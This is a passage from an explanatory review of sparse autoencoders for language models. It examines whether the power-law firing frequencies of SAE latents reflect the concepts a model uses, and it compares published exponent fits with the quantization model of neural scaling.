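# What power-law frequencies of sparse autoencoder features do and do not show about a model's concepts

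## Sparse autoencoders, firing frequencies and power laws

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, using a few active units out of many thousands or millions. These units, called latents, differ widely in how often they are active. When researchers rank the latents by frequency and plot them, the curve roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a long text appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Many latents seem to respond to things a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, but few papers have directly tested whether the curve shows which concepts a model uses and how often.

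### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, the list has 768 entries. Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as few properties are present at once.

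An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_i$ gives the strength of latent $i$ on that token, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ gives its direction. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. A dictionary usually has many more directions than $x$ has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and *Scaling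 Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports dictionaries of up to 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second part, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. It pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain active, because it penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires.

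Two later designs avoid the shrinkage. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Its JumpReLU function sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of latents above their thresholds. With TopK, $k$ latents fire on every token, however easy the token is to rebuild, while in the L1 and JumpReLU versions the number can vary from token to token.

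### Counting firings

A latent fires on a token when its value there is above zero. Its firing frequency, which Bricken and colleagues call its density, is the share of tokens on which it fires. Over $T$ tokens,

$$f_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[z_i(t) > 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if latent $i$ fires on token $t$ and 0 otherwise. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Adding up the frequencies of all latents and swapping the order of the two sums gives

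$$\sum_i f_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i(t) > 0] = L_0$$

so the frequencies always sum to L0. In a TopK dictionary with 32,768 latents and $k = 128$, one of the sizes that Gao and colleagues tested, the average latent must fire on one token in 256. The designer has fixed that average before any training.

A perfectly flat frequency curve and a steep power law can have the same L0, so L0 does not determine the curve's shape. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats the total number of matches between tokens and latents as a budget, and notes that the simplest allocation would give every latent the same number of tokens.

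Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million. Leaving dead latents out of a rank-frequency curve cuts off its low-frequency end. If firings were independent from token to token, a latent with a true frequency of one in 100 million would count as dead about 90% of the time.

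### A latent is not a concept

A concept, unlike a latent, is a property of the input that the model represents or that a person could name. Much of the literature calls both "features", which makes them easy to confuse. Some recent papers distinguish them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, uses "feature" only for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it.

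The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues is a good illustration because a program can check whether a character is Arabic. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. The latent is therefore highly selective, but about a fifth of its firings, mostly weak ones, are on other text. It also misses some Arabic. In the examples they inspected, it did not fire on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another latent fired instead. Its firing frequency is a property of that latent in that dictionary, and only a rough guide to how often Arabic occurs.

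Changing the dictionary can change the count even when the text and the model stay the same. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. This replaces one frequent entry in the ranking with three rarer ones. In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent fires instead, as when a latent for numerical quantities stops firing on dates.

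### Zipf's law and its flattened version

In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. An exact inverse relation to rank would predict 34,986 for "of" and 23,324 for "and", so the fit is close for one and loose for the other. The general form is

$$f(r) \propto r^{-s}$$

where $r$ is the rank, $f(r)$ is the frequency at that rank and $s$ is the rank exponent. Zipf's law in the narrow sense has $s$ near 1. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope $-s$, which is why people plot rank-frequency curves on logarithmic axes.

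For words, a slightly different formula fits better. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, uses the Zipf-Mandelbrot curve,

$$f(r) \propto (r + b)^{-s}$$

with $s$ about 1 and an offset $b$ of about 2.7. The offset matters only near the top. With those values the first word is 1.27 times as frequent as the second, where the pure law would make it twice as frequent, while between ranks 1,000 and 2,000 the ratio is 2 to within a fraction of a percent. Ayonrinde fits the same curve to the latents of published SAEs.

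Some flattening at the top of the latent frequency curve may be unavoidable, based on a short calculation rather than a published result. Word frequencies sum to 1, since each word in a text counts toward exactly one frequency. Latent frequencies sum to L0, which is often in the tens or hundreds, yet no latent can fire on more than 100% of tokens. Under a pure law with $s = 1$, the frequencies of 32,768 latents sum to about 11 times the highest frequency, so L0 could not exceed about 11. A dictionary of that size with $k = 128$ therefore cannot follow the pure law all the way up. If it follows a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve with $s = 1$, the offset must be about 16 or more, regardless of what the latents represent.

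### Two ways of plotting the same frequencies

Some papers plot frequency against rank. Others, including one by Bricken and colleagues, draw a histogram of how many latents have each frequency, with frequency on a logarithmic scale. The same data give different slopes in the two plots, so it is easy to mistakenly compare exponents that measure different things.

To convert one into the other, start from the meaning of rank: the rank of a latent with frequency $f$ is the number of latents that fire at least that often. If $f = C r^{-s}$ for some constant $C$, then

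$$r = \left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{1/s} \propto f^{-1/s}$$

The number of latents in a narrow band of frequencies is the change in $r$ across that band, so differentiating gives the density:

$$p(f) \propto \left|\frac{dr}{df}\right| \propto f^{-(1 + 1/s)}$$

The density exponent is therefore $a = 1 + 1/s$. A histogram with logarithmic bins has a different slope because its bins widen in proportion to $f$. The count per unit of log frequency is therefore $f \cdot p(f)$, which is proportional to $f^{-1/s}$.

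For $s = 1$ the density falls as $f^{-2}$ and the logarithmic histogram as $f^{-1}$. Suppose 100,000 latents follow $f(r) = 1/r$ exactly, with the first firing on every token:

| Firing frequency | Number of latents | Contribution to L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and above | 10 | 2.9 |
| 1% to 10% | 90 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 900 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 9,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 90,000 | 2.3 |

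After the first row, each step down multiplies the number of latents by ten, which corresponds to the slope of $-1$ in the logarithmic histogram. The band is also ten times narrower, so the density rises a hundredfold. The last column shows that every tenfold band of frequency accounts for about the same share of the firing, which happens only when $s = 1$. The bottom row contains nine-tenths of the latents, which together make up about 2.3 of the 12.1 latents active on an average token.

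As $s$ moves away from 1, the rank curve and the logarithmic histogram change in opposite directions, one getting steeper and the other shallower. For $s = 2$, the density exponent is 1.5 and the histogram has a slope of $-0.5$. For $s = 0.5$, the density exponent is 3 and the histogram slope is $-2$. Swapping the axes of a rank-frequency plot also changes its slope, which can cause confusion. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman drew a million random numbers from a density with exponent 2.5 and plotted their cumulative distribution, which is a rank-frequency plot with rank on the vertical axis. The slope was $-1.5$, but with the axes in their usual orientation the same data have $s = 2/3$.

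The Zipf-Mandelbrot offset $b$ does not affect the conversion. Solving for rank gives $r = (C/f)^{1/s} - b$, and $b$ disappears when we differentiate with respect to $f$. A rank curve that bends at the top can therefore correspond to a density that is an exact power law up to a maximum frequency.

*The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2019) shows that the two forms are equivalent only when counts are large, because counts are whole numbers. For $s = 1$, the exact share of items that occur $n$ times is proportional to $1/(n(n+1))$, where the conversion gives $1/n^2$. The two differ by 1% at a hundred occurrences and by a factor of two at one. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a latent with frequency 0.001% fires about once, so the conversion is least accurate for the latents at the bottom of the table above. The choice of form also matters for words. *Large-Scale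 Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested 31,075 texts and found that a power law in the cumulative distribution was acceptable for about 40% of them, and a power law in the density for only about 15%.

### Four explanations

Suppose that the curve for latents is at least close to a power law. There are four main candidates for why:

- The concepts a model represents themselves occur with power-law frequencies, and the latents track them.
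- Words and tokens already follow Zipf's law in the text, and latents that respond to particular words or tokens inherit their counts.
- The training of the dictionary, with its sparsity constraint, limited size and uneven updates, spreads firings unequally among latents whatever the concepts are doing.
- Many random processes with no relevant structure give Zipf-like curves, as when keys struck at random, space bar included, produce "words", so the curve needs no special cause in the model or the text.

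More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A latent for a rare surname may represent a concept while its firing frequency partly reflects how often the name appears in the text, and training can also distort that frequency.

A dictionary can lack latents for concepts the model knows. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they could find latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reached a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. They infer that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion living latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and they speculate that the pattern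 is linked to Zipf's law. The dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can together identify it.

It would also be useful to estimate how many rare concepts lie below the threshold. If the curve shows concept frequencies and continues with $s = 1$ past the end of the dictionary, the conversion above implies that for every concept above the threshold, there are nine more with frequencies between a tenth of the threshold and the threshold. This is extrapolated from the formula, and nobody has measured those rarer concepts. The extrapolation fails if training produced the tail, because the tail would then describe the SAE rather than the model's concepts. If the latents have inherited word counts, the estimate is partly a count of rare words, which one could get from the text without an SAE.

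This assumption already affects how researchers test SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known concepts to check what an SAE recovers. By default it gives those concepts Zipfian frequencies, on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. The works it cites for this include Piantadosi's review, which is about words, and Ayonrinde's paper, which measured latents.

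## What has been measured in trained dictionaries

Three papers report a rank exponent for SAEs trained on language models, with values from 0.57 to 1.20. Two papers from 2026 plot similar curves for a text-search model and an image model, and older work shows firing frequencies as histograms. All of these papers were mainly about other topics, such as pruning SAEs or building search engines. Several leave out details that matter for comparing them, such as the layer or the range of ranks used in the fit.

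### Three fits to language models

The closest match to Zipf's law comes from Ayonrinde, who analysed SAEs that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 and released. He ran an SAE over 100 million tokens, counted how often each latent fired, and fitted a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve to the ranked counts. For activations of GPT-2 small's size, he found an exponent $s$ of about 1.0 and an offset $b$ of about 6.8. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. He does not state the layer or the width of the dictionary, but the curve runs past rank 24,000.

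The offset makes this curve flatter at the top than the curve for words. The most frequent latent fires about 1.13 times as often as the second and 14 times as often as the hundredth. Without the offset, those ratios would be 2 and 100.

The same offset cannot hold for every SAE, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents with $k = 128$ needs an offset of at least about 16. By the same calculation, which is not in Ayonrinde's paper, an offset of 6.8 limits L0 to about 66 at that width. Quadrupling the width raises the limit only to about 76, which fits Ayonrinde's report that similar parameters work across widths.

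Beyond rank 20,000, latents fire less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. He also plotted firing frequency against rank for an SAE before training, where the drop begins near rank 3,000, compared with 24,000 after training.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own TopK SAEs on the second layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The dictionaries had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, with $k$ set to 64, 128 and 256, so at every size the average latent fired on one token in 256. They counted firings on 100,000 held-out tokens and fitted a straight line to log frequency against log rank. The exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, with $R^2$ between 0.868 and 0.887, and larger dictionaries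 had slightly shallower slopes. Here too, the rarest latents fired much less often than a power law predicts.

The small sample of 100,000 tokens probably does not explain this drop, although rare latents can seem even rarer when they have few chances to fire. If the curves had followed a Zipf-Mandelbrot law with the fitted slopes throughout, even the rarest latent would have fired at least about 25 times in the sample. This estimate uses only the widths, the values of $k$ and the fact that no frequency can exceed 100%.

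The drop may have affected the slopes, though. A straight-line fit gives every latent equal weight, and most latents are near the bottom of the ranking. In a dictionary of 32,768, the ranks beyond 10,000 contain 69% of the latents but take up only 11% of the logarithmic axis. Peter and Søgaard say their exponents describe the central region of the curve, but do not give the range of ranks they fitted. If they included the whole curve, the drop made their slopes steeper.

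In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) fitted a power law only to ranks 100 to 10,000, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The exponent was 0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one with about 32,000. They do not give the layer, L0 or number of tokens for these fits.

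Peter and Søgaard's results show a shallower slope for the dictionary that is twice as wide, but the range of ranks measured could explain the difference. Ranks 100 to 10,000 reach 61% of the way through the smaller dictionary and only 31% of the way through the larger one. If the curve steepens gradually, stopping earlier gives a shallower slope even when the overall shape is the same.

A broad flat top could also lower these exponents. With $s = 1$, a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve falls by the same factor as the first SAE's fitted line between ranks 100 and 10,000 if its offset is about 240, and by the same factor as the second's if its offset is about 670. Such curves would bend visibly on logarithmic axes. These offsets are calculated from the formula, not fitted to the data, but they show that an exponent well below 1 over a limited range does not rule out an exponent near 1 further down the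 ranking.

### Histograms with two peaks

Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of firing frequency for many SAEs, all trained with the L1 penalty on small one-layer language models. They did not fit exponents. Many of the histograms have two peaks. In one example, the peaks are at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. The first may itself consist of two peaks, one of them near one token in 1,000.

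Almost all the latents in the more frequent group seemed interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group did. Bricken and colleagues call the rarer group the "ultralow density cluster" and think it is an artifact of SAE training, not a property of the language model. In small experiments the two groups were often completely separate. In SAEs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty they overlapped, but could still be told apart by also looking at each latent's bias and how closely its encoder and decoder directions matched.

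A single power law would not produce two peaks, because on a histogram with logarithmic bins the number of latents would keep rising toward lower frequencies until there were no latents left. On a rank-frequency curve, a peak appears as a shallow stretch, because many latents have similar frequencies, and the gap between two peaks appears as a steep fall. The drops found by Ayonrinde and by Peter and Søgaard could therefore be the lower edge of a main peak, with or without another group of latents below it.

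A study can detect that other group only if it uses enough tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million would fire about ten times in Ayonrinde's 100 million tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, it would almost certainly not fire, so it would look dead.

Neel Nanda, whose replication appears alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, found an even larger group of rare latents in an SAE for another one-layer model. More than half of the SAE's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and none were dead. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired on one input. When latents fire together in rare bursts, their estimated frequencies depend heavily on whether the sample includes a burst.

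Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contained more latents, including rarer ones, and took this as a sign that they had not found every feature in even a one-layer model. The lower end of the frequency curve therefore moves as the dictionary grows, so a drop at rank 20,000 in one SAE may not be at the same frequency as a drop in another.

### Text search and images

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on document-search models so that latents could replace words in BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare terms more weight. They plotted how often latents occurred in MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, alongside the same curve for words. The latents came from a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and $k = 16$, trained on the final layer of a model called Nomic.

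The latent curve was roughly Zipfian. It began with a pronounced group of very common latents and then fell less steeply than the word curve. Clavié and colleagues do not report an exponent, but their direct comparison with words is useful because the other studies either compare latents with exponents from other texts or do not compare them with words at all.

Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, applied the same idea to images. They trained an SAE with 18,432 latents on layer 26 of SigLIP2, an image model that divides each picture into 729 patches. The training images were ordinary photographs, and 16 latents could fire on each patch. The researchers then measured the latents' frequencies in seven image collections, including birds, cars, food and textures. Straight-line fits on logarithmic axes gave exponents from 1.20 to 2.32, with $R^2$ between 0.917 and 0.973.

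These exponents are much harder to compare with the others, because Han and colleagues counted images instead of tokens or patches. For each image, they added up every latent's strength over all the patches and kept only the 16 latents with the highest totals. An image had about 3,133 active latents before this step, which removed about 99.5% of them. Across a whole collection, only 527 to 3,240 of the 18,432 latents ranked in the top 16 for any image.

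A latent that fires weakly in every image can therefore have a count of zero. The fitted curve shows how often latents dominate an image, and these frequencies are probably more unequal than the frequencies with which they fire. Han and colleagues conclude that visual latents are more heavy-tailed than language, but they compare filtered counts of images with unfiltered counts of words.

The sparsity setting $k$ seems to matter a great deal here. In a separate test on bird photographs, the share of searches whose top result was correct fell from 51% to 4% when $k$ rose from 16 to 128. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to most latents appearing in almost every image at the higher setting, which makes their frequencies nearly equal.

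### Power laws in other quantities

Other properties of SAEs also roughly follow power laws, such as the spread of the dictionary's directions, but they are not evidence about how often features fire. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) treated the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B as a cloud of points and computed the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how widely the cloud spreads along one axis. The eigenvalues would be about equal if the cloud were round, but they fell off roughly as a power law. Over the 100 largest eigenvalues, the slope was $-0.24$ at layer 0, $-0.47$ at layer 12 and $-0.25$ at layer 24.

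Peter and Søgaard repeated the calculation on their own SAEs and found steeper slopes, from $-0.54$ to $-0.72$, with $R^2$ between 0.916 and 0.922. They interpret this to mean that a few latents capture most of the variance in the data. But the calculation uses only the decoder's weights and counts each direction once, so shuffling the firing frequencies among the latents would not change the eigenvalues.

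Mean squared activation, which Peter and Søgaard also measured, is more closely related to frequency. It averages the square of a latent's strength over all tokens, including those where the strength is zero:

$$E[z_i^2] = f_i \cdot E[z_i^2 \mid z_i > 0]$$

The first factor is the firing frequency and the second is the average squared strength when the latent fires. The slopes for this quantity ranged from $-1.03$ to $-1.27$, close to those for frequency, but the fits were worse, with $R^2$ between 0.741 and 0.857.

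Ranking latents by frequency and by mean squared activation can give similar slopes but different orders, because a rare latent can fire strongly and a common one weakly. Peter and Søgaard tested both rankings as ways to shrink an SAE by keeping only the top-ranked latents. Ranking by mean squared activation consistently gave better reconstructions than ranking by frequency, so the two orders must differ.

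Reconstruction loss also tends to fall as a power of the number of latents. Michaud and colleagues show how this could follow from concept frequencies. In their simplest model, concept $i$ occurs with a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and an SAE with $N$ latents has one for each of the $N$ most common concepts. The part of the loss that more latents could remove comes from the concepts that are left over:

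$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

The rank exponent is then $s = 1 + \alpha$, and the loss exponent is $\alpha$. The sum converges only if $\alpha > 0$, that is, $s > 1$.

Michaud and colleagues estimate from the Gemma Scope curves that $\alpha$ would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents matched concepts one to one. This appears to be a slip, because it treats the size of the measured slope as $\alpha$, when by their definition it is $1 + \alpha$. Slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$ would correspond to an $\alpha$ of about $-0.43$ and $-0.26$, and the model does not give a power law in the loss for those values. The measured frequencies are therefore inconsistent with this simple account of the loss. Michaud and colleagues warn that latents may not match concepts one to one, which could explain the inconsistency.

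They also describe another way for the loss to follow a power law. Some properties vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can represent such a property a little more accurately by using more latents for it. The loss could then keep falling even if the SAE were finding few new concepts. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence about how often latents fire, and even weaker evidence about how often concepts occur.

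### Comparing the results

The table includes only measurements of how often latents occur. L0 is per token for the text models and per patch for the image model.

| Study | Model and layer | Latents (L0) | Sample | Ranks fitted | Exponent $s$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2, layer not stated | Not stated | 100 million tokens | All; 100–20,000 | About 1.0, with $b$ about 6.8 | 0.982; 0.996 |
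| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2B, layer 2 | 16,384 (64), 32,768 (128), 65,536 (256) | 100,000 tokens | Not stated | 1.00–1.20 | 0.868–0.887 |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2, layer not stated | About 16,000 and 32,000 (not stated) | Not stated | 100–10,000 | 0.74 and 0.57 | Not stated |
| Clavié and colleagues | Nomic, final layer | 32,768 (16) | MS MARCO passages | No fit | Shallower than words | None |
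| Han and colleagues | SigLIP2, layer 26 | 18,432 (16) | Seven image collections, counted by image | All latents that appear | 1.20–2.32 | 0.917–0.973 |

Every study found that a few latents occur far more often than most others. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. The term can be confusing because the most frequent latents make up this tail but appear at the head of a rank-frequency curve.

The studies also partly agree about the two ends of the curve. The top of Ayonrinde's curve is flatter than a pure power law, and Clavié and colleagues found a group of latents near saturation there. Ayonrinde found a steep fall at the other end, as did Peter and Søgaard. Michaud and colleagues' range excludes both ends, so their result neither supports nor contradicts these findings. A high $R^2$ in the middle is also not enough to show that the curve is a power law, since other curves can look nearly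 straight over the same range.

The exponents for language models differ by a factor of two. On Ayonrinde's curve, the latent at rank 100 fires about 94 times as often as the one at rank 10,000. The same ratio is between 100 and 250 on Peter and Søgaard's slopes, and on Michaud and colleagues' it is about 30 for the smaller SAE and 14 for the larger. The last two studies both used Gemma 2 models, so model family can't explain the gap between them. But they used different SAE designs and probably different ranges of ranks, and Peter and Søgaard report that the Gemma Scope SAEs had at least ten times as much training data as theirs. The published fits don't vary these factors one at a time.

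The disagreement greatly affects any estimate of how many rare concepts an SAE has missed. The figure of nine missing concepts for every one found, within the next tenfold drop in frequency, is based on an exponent of 1. An exponent of 1.20 would give about six, and 0.57 would give about 56.

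## The view that frequencies reflect the model's concepts

The most direct interpretation of the curve is that a few latents fire often because they track common concepts, and most fire rarely because they track rare ones. Ranking latents by frequency would then also rank concepts by frequency. The main arguments for this view are an analogy with words and a theory of how networks learn. One experiment with SAEs also seems to support it.

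### The analogy with words

Ayonrinde offers two hypotheses for why some features fire more often than others. He sees features as the units of meaning in a language model's computation, as words are in a sentence, so a similar mechanism could make both follow Zipf's law. People also meet some concepts more often than others, so latents that match human concepts should differ in how often they fire.

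The second idea is hard to dispute, but it implies only that frequencies are unequal, which is also true of a log-normal distribution. The argument for a power law therefore depends on the analogy with words, and on why words follow Zipf's law, for which there are many rival explanations. If some words are common because people often need to talk about the things they refer to, the same could well be true of concepts. The analogy is harder to draw if the explanation is random typing, because it is unclear what inside a model would correspond to the space bar that ends each word.

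Ayonrinde favours preferential attachment, in which words that are already common tend to get used more. But he applies this to SAEs as a process during training, in which latents that happen to activate strongly at the start receive more updates, improve, and then fire more widely. This could make latents unequal even if concepts did not follow a power law, so it supports a different explanation of the curve.

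Concepts also differ from words in that many can apply to the same token. Each position in a text holds only one word, so a more common word leaves less room for the others, but a model could have a hundred concepts that each apply to half of all tokens.

Peter and Søgaard propose a "Dictionary Power Law Hypothesis" and read the curve as evidence of a "hierarchical organization" in which a small number of features matter much more than the rest. The exponent strongly affects how concentrated the firings are. If 100,000 latents follow a pure power law with $s = 1$, the top 1% account for about 62% of all firings. With $s = 0.57$, the lowest published fit, they account for about 13%.

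"Hierarchical" can also mean that some concepts are nested inside others, as "dog" is inside "animal", but a frequency curve contains no information about nesting. Suppose one latent fires on 10% of tokens and another on 1%. The curve is the same whether the second fires only where the first does or the two fire independently and coincide on 0.1% of tokens.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

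The theory comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain neural scaling laws, the finding that a network's loss (its average prediction error) falls roughly as a power of its size and of the amount of training data. Their model assumes that predicting text requires a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. Skill number $k$ helps on a share of tokens that follows a power law:

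$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The constant $\zeta(1+\alpha)$ makes the shares add up to 1. As in the later version of the theory for SAEs, the rank exponent is $s = 1 + \alpha$. Now suppose that the average loss on tokens that need a skill is $\ell_0$ for a network without it and $\ell_1$ for a network with it. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills has the loss

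$$L_n = \ell_1 \sum_{k \le n} p_k + \ell_0 \sum_{k > n} p_k = \ell_1 + (\ell_0 - \ell_1) \sum_{k > n} p_k$$

Replacing the last sum with an integral from $n$ to infinity gives

$$L_n \approx \ell_1 + \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_1}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The model learns each skill in a jump, but over thousands of skills the jumps average out to a smooth curve. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to network size, and the removable part of the loss falls as network size to the power $-\alpha$.

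If a network needs $\tau$ examples to learn a skill, it can learn every skill with $D p_k \ge \tau$ from a training set of $D$ examples. The last skill learned is therefore at $n \propto D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many parameters cut the removable loss by a factor of about 2.5, and ten times as much data cuts it by about 1.9.

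Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input was a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits was on, and its position identified which of 500 tasks the network had to do. Each task was to decide whether three particular bits among the remaining 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The $k$th most common task occurred with frequency proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha$ was 0.4.

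The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, on up to 5 million examples. The loss fell roughly along the predicted power laws, though less cleanly for parameters than for data. On any single task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, and the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure, because they built in both the separate skills and their power-law frequencies.

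### The evidence from language models

For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Across the six smallest models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. Under the theory, this implies skill frequencies with $s$ of about 1.08.

To look for the skills directly, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, they computed a gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's weights would change its loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same mechanism to predict them. Many of the clusters made sense, including one for continuing a number sequence. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, cluster size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24.

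The researchers considered this encouraging but put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with anything from about 1.04 to 1.44. The sample was also small for this purpose. A curve that reaches rank 1,000 needs at least 1,000 clusters, so the 10,000 tokens averaged ten or fewer per cluster. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token every time. The researchers usually found a coherent reason for the grouping beyond the shared token, but the size of such a cluster must still depend partly on how common the token is.

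The predicted value is also uncertain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) refitted the Pythia losses with a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove. Adding this constant, which the original fit had left out, nearly doubled the exponent. The predicted $s$ then rises to about 1.16, which is closer to the measured 1.24 but no better as a test, given the error bars.

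Going from skills to latents takes a further step, because in the quantization model each token needs at most one skill, while dozens of latents may fire on it. A model may also represent a concept on a token where the concept does not help with the prediction. In their 2025 paper on SAEs, Michaud and colleagues nevertheless consider treating features as quanta, an idea they call "highly speculative". They cite published scaling exponents for language models of 0.07 and 0.34, which would correspond to $s$ values of 1.07 and 1.34.

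Some of the SAE fits are in this range, but Ayonrinde's is about 1.0, where the theory fails. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model gives a parameter-scaling exponent of zero when the skill-frequency exponent is 1, contrary to what researchers observe. With $s = 1$ and a finite number of skills $M$, the removable loss that remains after a model learns $n$ skills is roughly proportional to $\ln(M/n)$, which is not a power law. For a million skills, every tenfold increase in the number of skills learned would remove about a sixth of the original removable loss.

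This doesn't refute the view, because the published fits are too imprecise. Exponents of 1.08 and 1.00 lead to opposite predictions about scaling, but the difference between them is small. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency falls by a factor of about 145 with the first and 100 with the second. The three sets of SAE fits differ from one another by far more than that.

### Scaling laws without power-law concepts

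Researchers still use the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training on repeated data, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why more expressive network designs should improve faster with scale. Both papers assume the model, so neither derivation is further evidence that skills have power-law frequencies.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it because the skills researchers find after training are often not interpretable, and because the model usually treats skills as independent although some build on others. Michaud and colleagues raised the second concern themselves in 2023. They thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces.

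Scaling laws can arise without power-law frequencies, which is a more serious problem for the argument. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress 10,240 artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. The feature frequencies fell off as a power law, exponentially or linearly. In the networks that stored only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, with an exponent close to $s - 1$, as in the quantization model.

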